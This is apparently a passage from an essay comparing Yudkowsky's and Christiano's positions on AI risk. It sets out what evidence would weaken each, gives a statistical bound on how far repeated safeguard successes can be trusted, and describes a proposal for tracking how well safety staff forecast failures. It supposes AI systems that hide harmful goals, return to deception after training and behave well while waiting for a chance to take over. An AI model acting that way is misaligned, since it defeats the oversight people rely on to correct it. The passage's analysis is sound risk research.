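New evidence could weaken either position. Yudkowsky's would look weaker if safeguards developed on one generation of AI kept working on much more capable ones without repair, if researchers reliably found harmful goals that colleagues had hidden in test models, or if AIs made takeover attempts that were unlikely to succeed and the resulting fixes held in later models. Christiano's would look weaker if each new generation brought several unfamiliar failures at once, or if deception returned in a subtler form after developers had trained it away. Discovering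 an AI that had behaved perfectly for months while waiting for an opening would be especially damaging to his position, because most of the evidence from its good behaviour would have been worthless.

A long run of successes wouldn't prove that a set of safeguards is reliable. If the safeguards worked through 20 upgrades in a row, the 95% upper bound on their chance of failing at the next one would still be about 14%, and that figure holds only if the next upgrade resembles the others. Yudkowsky could reply that the critical upgrade won't resemble them, since it will be the first to give an AI a real chance of taking over.

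A commenter on *Irretrievability* suggests asking how much safety staff at AI companies learn from one model to the next. To find out, staff could write down before each release which safeguards they expect to fail and what new problems they expect, then compare the list with what happens. If surprises became rarer even as the models became much more capable, that would be a reason to trust their forecasts a little further ahead. If every release surprised them, they would have little basis for expecting to get the critical one right.
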